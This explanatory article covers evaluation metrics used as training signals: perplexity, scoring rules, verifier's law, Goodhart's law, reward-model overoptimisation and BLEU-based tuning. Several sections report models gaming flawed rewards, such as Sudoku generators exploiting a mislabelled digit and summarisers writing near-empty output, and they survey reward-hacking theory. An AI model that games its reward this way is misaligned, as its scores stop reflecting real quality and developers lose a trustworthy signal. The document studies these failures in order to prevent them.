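# Evaluation metrics as training signals: why the quality of a language model depends on how it is scored

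## What an evaluation metric is and how it shapes a model

An evaluation metric is a procedure that gives a model's output a score meant to represent its quality. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, outputs text. Nearly any procedure that produces a number can serve as a metric, such as counting the phrases that a translation shares with a professional's version, or running a program that the model wrote to see whether it works. Developers care about the true quality of the text, which is slow and expensive to establish, and they usually approximate it with careful expert judgement. Many metrics compare the model's output with a reference text, which is an answer written by a human.

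Developers use metrics to report how good a finished model is, but also to select training data, choose among a model's outputs, and train models directly to score higher. A fault in the metric can therefore become a fault in the model.

### Two ways of training a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), "blue" should get a fairly high probability after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and "refrigerator" a tiny one. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a huge collection of text. For each token in a passage, a program looks up the probability the model gave that token based on the ones before it, then adjusts the model's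 internal numbers to raise that probability a little. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the passage.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, trains the model on its own answers. The model produces several complete answers to a prompt, and some procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem and one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward, which gives 0.75 for the right answer and -0.25 for each wrong one. The update then makes the tokens of the right answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these differences. In symbols, the goal is to find the model π that maximises the expected value of r(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is an answer that π produces,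 and r is the reward.

The reward r can come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human preferences, or from a mechanical check such as an answer key, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Either way, r is an evaluation metric that is also used to train the model. Pretraining provides a signal at every token of human-written text, while reinforcement learning often provides one number for a whole answer, so what the model learns at this stage depends almost entirely on where that number comes from.

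### Perplexity, in three tokens

Pretraining looks as if it involves no metric at all, but it does. Take a test text that begins "The cat" and continues "sat on cushions", and suppose a model gives the three tokens of the continuation these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| sat | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| on | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| cushions | 1/8 | 2.08 |

The average of the last column, 1.39, is the model's cross-entropy on this text, the quantity that pretraining reduces. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 4. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is also 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. One that gave "cushions" a probability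 of only 1 in 1,000, with the other two unchanged, would have a perplexity of 20, so a single low-probability token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text.

A lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on unseen articles. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two words.

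### Pretraining optimises a scoring rule

Statisticians developed the theory behind this for forecasting, including weather forecasting. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the actual probabilities, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is strictly proper, and maximising it is the same as minimising cross-entropy.

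The choice of scoring rule can change what the same network learns from the same text. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "blue" 70 per cent of the time and "grey" the other 30. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that assigns these words probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent has an expected score of −0.61, which is better than the −0.76 for 90 and 10 or the −0.69 for 50 and 50. Another rule, which sounds just as sensible, scores the model by the probability it gave to the word that came. Under this rule, the accurate 70 and 30 averages only 0.58, while 90 and 10 averages 0.66 and complete certainty in "blue" averages 0.70. Training on this second rule would therefore produce a model that always assigns complete certainty to one word.

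Other strictly proper rules exist, but the logarithmic one dominates partly because it is easier to compute. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that it is the only one that depends solely on the probability of what was observed. Rules such as the Brier score, which uses squared differences between forecast and outcome, need the probability of every possible outcome, and there are far too many possible texts to compute them all.

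### What the logarithmic score leaves out

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only about the next token. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that Metaculus, a website for forecasting tournaments, uses the logarithmic score. Forecasts there are scored against events in the world, whereas a model's predictions in pretraining are scored against whatever somebody wrote. If 60 of every 100 passages on some medical question repeat a myth, a model gets the best possible score by giving the myth a probability of 60 per cent. The formula doesn't measure usefulness either, so a token of spam counts as much as a token of a good textbook unless developers filter out the spam.

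The score is also a poor guide to an answer as a whole, because it averages over tokens. Suppose a model copying a string of 1,000 digits gives 999 of them a probability of 1 and the last a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its perplexity is about 1.007, which is almost perfect, but the copy is almost certain to be wrong. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a wide class of language models. If such a model can confidently copy strings of any length that follow some pattern, then for long enough strings there is another string that it copies wrongly and whose perplexity is almost the same. They tested this with a string of zeros and a second string that was identical except for a one at the end. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the second correctly collapsed while the two perplexities converged,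 cleanly in a small model and more noisily in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

A model's confidence can also make perplexity a misleading guide to accuracy. Veličković and colleagues consider a yes-or-no task on which a model always has the same confidence. By their formula, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and 80 per cent confident has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85 per cent of the time and 99 per cent confident has a perplexity of 2.01, slightly worse than the 2.00 of a coin flip. The logarithmic score correctly penalises the second model's overconfidence, but a developer who wanted the most right answers would choose the wrong model by using perplexity.

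Perplexity is still useful. Jurafsky and Martin observe that it usually improves along with performance on real tasks, though they advise checking on the task itself where possible. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found an exception in financial models that had been compressed to make them cheaper to run. Perplexity on general text ranked the compressed models correctly for classification tasks but incorrectly for questions about numbers.

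Perplexity is even less reliable when a second model uses it to score generated text. In one comparison in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), a text generator had a 4.6-fold advantage in perplexity over its rival, but its text was judged no better in quality. It often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, and repetition is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity.

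### Three routes from a metric to a model

A metric shapes a model most directly when it is used as the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) or the reward. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on 52,000 examples of instructions with good responses, once with the usual logarithmic loss and once with a version of the Brier score applied token by token, keeping the other settings the same. The Brier version scored about 3.3 points higher in translation, averaged over four language directions, on BLEU, a metric that counts phrases shared with a reference text. For the larger LLaMA-13B, the gain was about 1.6 points. BLEU has faults of its own, and the model trained with the logarithmic score remained better at writing and role-play. Even so, changing only the scoring formula produced noticeably different models.

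The second route is selection. A developer can sample sixteen answers from a model, keep the one with the highest score, and possibly train the model on answers selected this way. The metric then shapes the model even though the training step never computes it. The same is true when developers use a metric to choose which documents to train on or which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) to release. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture from a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert says that developers make all such decisions using scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a metric attached.

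Competition is the third way a metric shapes a model, and it acts through the people who build the model. In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei describes good evaluations as "the objective function for AI researchers" and thinks that a key part of a team leader's job is to dictate which one to optimise. Wei, who has built benchmarks, says that one catches on when it gives a single number, nobody disputes the grading, and a manager cares about the result. According to Lambert, AI companies work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations and publish a subset at the end. Outsiders cannot tell which public benchmarks a company held back as a fair test and which it spent months trying to improve on.

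These routes increasingly use the same software. Lambert describes a move towards writing the code for a task once, as an environment that can both train a model and measure it. One public collection holds more than 2,500 such environments. Sharing the code saves work, but a mistake in the grading code then distorts the training and the test in the same direction.

### The argument that better metrics make better models

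Put together, the routes suggest an argument:

1. Training, selection and competition raise whatever score developers point them at.
2. Metrics differ in how closely they follow true quality.
3. So, with the same data, network and computing budget, a developer who optimises a metric that follows quality more closely will end up with a better model.

In *The Second Half* (2025), AI researcher Shunyu Yao concludes from recent progress in reinforcement learning that evaluation is becoming more important than training.

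The first two premises are hard to dispute. The conclusion needs more care, because "follows quality closely" is ambiguous. A metric may follow quality closely on the outputs of today's models but not on the unusual outputs that heavy optimisation produces. It can also measure quality well but be a poor training signal. When Shao and colleagues trained models from scratch, those trained with the logarithmic score learned fastest and performed best at the end, ahead of models trained with two other scoring rules that are also proper and have the same ideal solution. They suspect that the logarithmic score gives a stronger signal early in training, though their settings had also been tuned for that score.

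The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Wei notes that breakthroughs often come with a big jump on some benchmark, but also that benchmarks become successful when an important paper claims a victory on them. Breakthroughs and successful benchmarks would therefore go together even if the benchmarks had done nothing to cause the breakthroughs.

### Verifier's law

The best-known version of the argument is narrower and concerns checking. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, July 2025) starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A solved sudoku, for example, can be checked much faster than it can be solved. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and testing a claim that a new diet is healthy takes years, even though the claim can be made in seconds. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer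 key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and good test cases do much the same for a program.

Wei's rule, which he calls verifier's law, is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability here means five things:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
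- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check correlates with the quality of the solution as tightly as possible;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

The list is based on the idea that a network learns most when it can take many steps with a lot of information in each. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It suits problems where a computer can grade any attempt exactly, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size.

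"Proportional" is more precise than the evidence allows, though the direction of the claim is much safer. Wei supports the rule by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, but, as Wei admits, benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular.

Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar claim that November in *Verifiability*. Karpathy argues that older software automated what people could specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. A model can practise a task if it can restart it, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Otherwise, progress has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to carry over. Karpathy thinks this is why models have advanced quickly in mathematics and code but lag in creative and strategic work. Karpathy's review of 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison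 (2025) excerpted, describes training on verifiable rewards as that year's major new stage.

Karpathy's conditions require that a reward exist, and Wei's fourth condition adds that it must measure quality accurately. Speed and volume help train a model on a bad metric as much as on a good one. For example, a word count is instant, can be run on a million essays at once and ranks them finely, but using it as a reward would train a model to write long essays, whether or not they were good.

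Training on a metric directly improves only what the metric measures. If a clear program and a tangled one pass the same tests, they earn the same reward, so training on that reward won't favour the clear one. Other qualities can still improve as a side effect, sometimes greatly. Models learn a great deal about language, for example, when they are scored only on predicting the next token. But other qualities can also get worse if sacrificing them is an easy way to raise the score. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

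## Why measuring with a metric differs from optimising against it

A metric can misjudge many individual outputs and still be worth optimising. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling. The gain in true quality depends on how strongly scores correlate with quality, and a short formula gives the exact gain in one idealised case.

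### The favourable case

Assume that score and true quality are jointly normal across the model's answers. Each then follows a bell curve, and a single number r, their correlation, describes how closely they go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. If both are in standard deviations from their averages, then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise is unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score raises the first term and leaves the noise at zero on average. The expected gain in quality is therefore r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve.

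*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected gap between the largest and smallest of 100 draws as 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, the expected maximum is half of that, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 answers therefore improves quality by an expected 1.25 standard deviations if the metric's correlation with quality is 0.5, and by 1.76 if it is 0.7. A developer with the weaker metric could match the larger gain by sampling more answers, but would need about 2,600 because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of draws. This estimate uses the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

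The highest-scoring answer is worse than its score suggests. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, an answer that scores 2.51 standard deviations above average is expected to be only 1.25 standard deviations above average in quality. Expected quality still rises with every extra candidate, so overoptimisation cannot happen here.

### A rare flaw that a test would miss

Researchers measure a metric's correlation with quality on ordinary outputs, often a few hundred that people have rated. Optimisation searches for unusual ones. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.7 with quality on almost all answers, but one answer in 10,000 has some feature that earns it the top score although its quality is only average. (The translation metric BLEURT turned out to have a flaw of this general kind, in sentences that it scored highly as translations of almost anything.) A test on 500 answers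 has a 95 per cent chance of containing no flawed answer at all, so the developer would probably see a correlation of 0.7 and no sign of trouble. Best-of-n sampling would then give these results:

| Answers sampled | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

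The metric is the same in every row, but it works well for picking among 100 answers and is useless for picking among 100,000. Reinforcement learning can reach the result in the bottom row faster because once a flawed answer earns a high reward, later batches contain more like it, so the flaw doesn't have to be found by chance each time.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

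In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The summary that a noisy grader scores highest out of 100 is probably good, but the grader has probably also overrated it. This is the shortfall in the bell-curve case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, since a developer who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the scores.

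In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range where the metric works. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may well be better, and a reward model can learn this. Training against it may then produce answers much longer than any it learned from, where more words no longer help. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

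The *causal* form can also involve length. Long answers may be better only because informative answers need more words. If so, padding an answer raises its score without improving it, even at ordinary lengths.

The *adversarial* form involves someone else with different goals. If an AI company's filter favours web pages with many citations, a spammer who finds out can add fake citations. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

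Overlong answers alone don't show which form of Goodhart's law is at work. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing a form from its symptoms without evidence of the mechanism. The right repair depends on the form. If the problem is extremal, rating some very long answers and retraining the reward model should help. If it is causal, the raters need to compare answers that differ in length but contain the same information.

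### Where exploitable errors come from

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, planted flaws in reward models to see how the flaws would affect training. They used Sudoku because a program can check exactly whether a completed grid is valid. They trained a small network to tell valid grids from invalid ones, then used its output as the reward for a second network that completed partly filled grids.

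| Flaw in the reward model's training data | Accuracy on held-out grids | Valid completions during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the grids were invalid ones labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | under 15% |
| 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 7% |
| Every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

The top row shows a labelling error. Only 500 of a million grids had the wrong label, but the reward model later accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers showed it. Soon about 85 per cent of the generator's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that over 80 per cent of the grids were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time, so the damage came from optimising the reward.

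In the middle row, every label was right, but an easy clue almost always predicted the label, so the reward model could rely on the clue instead of the rules of Sudoku. The bottom row shows the effect of a gap in coverage. The reward model wrongly accepted only 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 that ended in other digits, which its training data did not include.

The same things happened with text. In a set of expert-marked translations, 98.3 per cent of the ellipses ("...") fell in passages without errors. After Pang and colleagues trained a translation system on a reward learned from these marks, over three quarters of its sampled translations contained an ellipsis. A summariser rewarded for being faithful to its source articles learned to write almost nothing. The shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven tokens, but over 90 per cent of the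 trained system's summaries had at most two. A near-empty summary contains no false statements, and the reward model had not been trained to score one as bad.

Pang and colleagues chose flaws that they expected to matter, and their models were small, so the experiments cannot show how often this happens in practice. But they show that high accuracy on a held-out test offers little protection against exploitation. The test grids came from the same source as the training grids and had the same gaps, so a metric also needs testing on outputs designed to exploit it.

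### Almost any imperfect metric is exploitable in principle

Developers can repair such flaws one at a time, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a limit to this approach in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy is a complete way of behaving, including the probability of each possible answer. They call a metric hackable if one policy can have a higher expected score than another but a lower expected true quality. They proved that if a model can adopt any policy, the only unhackable metrics are those that rank all policies exactly as true quality does and useless ones that give every policy the same score.

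Ranking every single answer correctly isn't enough. Suppose a model can give three answers:

| Answer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The metric puts the answers in the right order, but it can still give the worse of two models a higher score. A model that always answers B has an expected quality of 1 and an expected score of 2, while one that tosses a coin between A and C has 1.5 for both. The general proof also uses the fact that expected score and expected quality are averages weighted by the policy's probabilities. Unless the two rise in exactly the same direction, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that already score nearly as high as possible, since small changes are still available there.

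The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, and a continuous range of policies. The last assumption is needed because, for any finite list of policies, such as five finished checkpoints, there is always an unhackable metric that is neither useless nor equivalent to true quality. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a household robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth the same to its owner. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, but rewarding it only for the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

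Calling a metric "hackable" is a much weaker criticism than it sounds. In the example with three answers, a model trained to the maximum score would always answer C, which is also the best answer by true quality. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable metric won't necessarily be hacked, and they concede that their definition may be too strict. A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts, is closer to what worries developers. It applies to metrics that correlate with true quality on the outputs of a reference model, and counts such a metric as hackable if the policy with the highest expected score has lower true quality than the reference model. Whether a metric is hackable in this sense depends on the result of optimisation, which researchers can measure.

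### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to rate outputs at every stage of optimisation would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human raters. They treated its score, called the gold score, as the true quality of an output. This model also compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold score changed.

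They also used KL divergence to measure how far optimisation had gone. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the optimised model to its probability under the original, averaged over the outputs that the optimised model produces. If a model has learned to give only answers from a group that used to make up 1 per cent of its output, without changing their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100.

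The curves are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For bell-curve quality, the largest possible gain at a given KL divergence is √2 × d standard deviations, so a straight line in d is what the favourable case would lead one to expect. Gao and colleagues found a line that bends down. The constants a and b differ between the two methods:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
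|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| The slope is zero when | a − 2b d = 0 | a − b − b log d = 0 |
| Peak at d = | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Back to the starting level at d = | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Larger reward models had a smaller b under both methods, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. As an invented example for best-of-n, suppose a is 1 and b falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The peak moves from d = 1.67 to d = 2.5, the best number of candidates rises from about 43 to about 1,400, and the gold score at the peak rises from 0.83 to 1.25. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, but the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so small reductions in b matter more. If a/b rises from 3 to 3.5, the KL divergence at the peak rises from 55 to 148.

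The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot be right there.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with forms of Goodhart's law. If the small reward model's score were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the small model's score but would never fall. They attribute this slower rise to the regressional form and link it to a. They expect that the fall in the gold score comes mostly from the extremal form, in which outputs become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. On this reading, b measures how poorly the reward model handles unfamiliar outputs.

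The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during training would help. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, splitting the training into k rounds adds b d log k to the gold score. With four rounds, the gold score at the distance where it used to peak would be about 2.4 times as high. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

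The biggest limitation is that the gold score comes from a large reward model rather than from people. Of 10 answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The highest of 100 was a passage about a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. The highest of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, above the sponge's. The experiment therefore measured how far the small model's scores depart from the large model's. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it did not measure any further gap between the large model's scores and what people want.

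The curves have nevertheless appeared in other settings. Some methods train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, and these evidently overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

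### Whether staying close to the original model is safe

A common precaution is to subtract a penalty proportional to the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so that the model stays close to where the reward model is most reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty did no more than stopping the training early.

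KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method would be wrong for the other. The divergence can also be large after a change that doesn't affect quality, such as a switch in spelling conventions, and small after a targeted change that does a lot of harm.

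*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model's average reward can, in theory, rise without limit while its average quality hardly changes, even if the model stays close to the original. The paper treats the reward as true quality plus an error. The result holds when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A model that learns to produce such outputs 1 per cent of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.15. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gives at least the same gain at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Average quality hardly changes because almost all of the model's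 outputs are the same as before. With bell-curve errors, making errors of 1,000 standard deviations 1 per cent of the output would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

Heavy tails can also undermine simple selection. Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and quality are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail, outputs above a very high score threshold are on average no better than outputs picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a similar analysis, found that a heavy enough tail can make score and quality negatively correlated among the top scores.

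Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors instead have light tails and are independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty makes quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found distributions close to a bell curve. They also searched for short token sequences with extreme rewards. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so a better search might find more extreme rewards.

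Light tails make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on quality. They illustrate this with a metric that makes errors only on middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all others perfectly. At every level of quality within that range, the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between score and quality is 0.52, slightly higher than for the weaker metric in the favourable case. But nearly all the very highest scores go to middling outputs that the metric has overrated, and no number of candidates will raise the winner's average quality more than one standard deviation above the mean. If score and quality were jointly normal with the same correlation, the winner would average 1.3 standard deviations above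 the mean with 100 candidates and 2.0 with 10,000. A developer therefore cannot work out from the correlation alone how far a metric can be optimised against before quality stops improving.

### How the safe limit grows with data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a reward model safer to optimise against, but found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They proved, in a simplified bell-curve setting, that with a reward model trained on M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Setting K below log M leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, while optimising past log M draws on no further information and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

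They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest reward models, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these scores, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data support logarithmic growth more firmly than the square root. The pattern also held, with a slightly worse fit, when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons.

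At this rate, large increases in data bring only small gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but only doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises its square root by 40 per cent. The experiment again used a model in place of human raters. It also selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so it did not test what happens when reinforcement learning leads a model to write answers the original would almost never have produced.

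## BLEU and ROUGE: training translation and summarisation systems on word overlap

In 2003, researchers began to train machine translation systems directly on an evaluation metric called BLEU, nearly two decades before Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM had introduced BLEU a year earlier. It counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference text, so it needs neither human ratings nor a neural network. ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, followed in 2004. The work on these two metrics was an early test of the argument that better metrics make better models.

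### How BLEU and ROUGE work

BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Suppose the reference text is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and a system outputs "the committee will meet on Monday". For runs of one to four words, BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
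|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 words | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 words | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 words | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

The geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product) is 0.604. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, because a system could output only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r words, with r larger than c, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c). In this example the penalty is e^(1 − 8/6), or 0.717, so the final score is 0.433. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100, which makes this 43.3 points.

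BLEU also limits, or clips, the number of matches. Every word of "the the the the the the" occurs in the reference, but the reference contains "the" only once, so only one of the six counts as a match.

The metric does not measure meaning. "The panel will convene again on Monday morning" is an accurate paraphrase of the reference, but it scores 38.3, less than the output that omitted "again" and "morning". Word order matters only within the matching runs of words. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) point out in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* that shuffling the matching pieces of a sentence need not change its score.

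Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where some of the errors in scoring single sentences average out. BLEU adds up the matching word sequences across all sentences, then divides by the total number of sequences in the system's output. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, cites evidence that BLEU is unreliable on test sets of fewer than 600 sentences. It also describes a study of chatbot replies in which word-overlap metrics had a correlation with human ratings of 0.1 for single replies but nearly 0.5 for groups of 100.

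ROUGE emphasises recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. In the example, ROUGE-1 recall is 6 of 8 words, or 0.75, and ROUGE-2 recall is 4 of 7 word pairs, or 0.57. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence is six words long. Researchers often combine recall with precision so that a summary cannot score well just by being long.

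### Minimum error rate training

Statistical translation systems of the 2000s built translations from phrase pairs extracted from large collections of translated text. They ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, such as the probability of each phrase pair, the fluency of the result, how far phrases had moved and the number of words. Cer and colleagues' two systems had 14 and 16 such features. The weights determined, for example, how much fluency counted relative to accuracy.

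Earlier methods chose weights that made good translations probable, which was only loosely related to the quality of the system's output. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed choosing the weights that gave the best score on the evaluation metric itself. This is hard because the metric depends only on the system's top-ranked translation of each sentence. A small change to a weight usually leaves all of these translations the same, so BLEU does not change. When one of them does change, BLEU jumps, so there is no useful gradient for an optimiser to follow.

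Och's method instead searches exactly along one weight at a time. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, describe the usual procedure:

1. Translate about a thousand development sentences with the current weights, and keep a list of the best candidates for each. These sentences must be separate from the ones that supplied the phrase pairs, because the system may have memorised long phrases from those.
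2. Choose one weight, w, and hold the others fixed. Each candidate's total is now a straight line, a + hw, where h is the candidate's value on the chosen feature and a is the contribution of all the other features.
3. For each sentence, find the values of w at which a different line becomes the highest. These are the only points where the winner changes.
4. Pool these points over all the sentences. BLEU is constant between neighbouring points, so calculating it once per interval finds the best w.
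5. Do this for every weight, make the change that helps most, and repeat until nothing helps. Run the whole search from several random starting points and keep the best result.
6. Translate the sentences again with the new weights, add any new candidates to the lists, and search again.

Suppose the list for the committee sentence has three candidates, and w is a bonus for each word in the output. The constants in the totals are invented:

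| Candidate | Total | Wins when | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the committee will meet | −2 + 4w | w is below 0.5 | 36.8 |
| the committee will meet on Monday | −3 + 6w | w is between 0.5 and 1 | 43.3 |
| the committee is going to be meeting again on Monday morning | −8 + 11w | w is above 1 | 27.9 |

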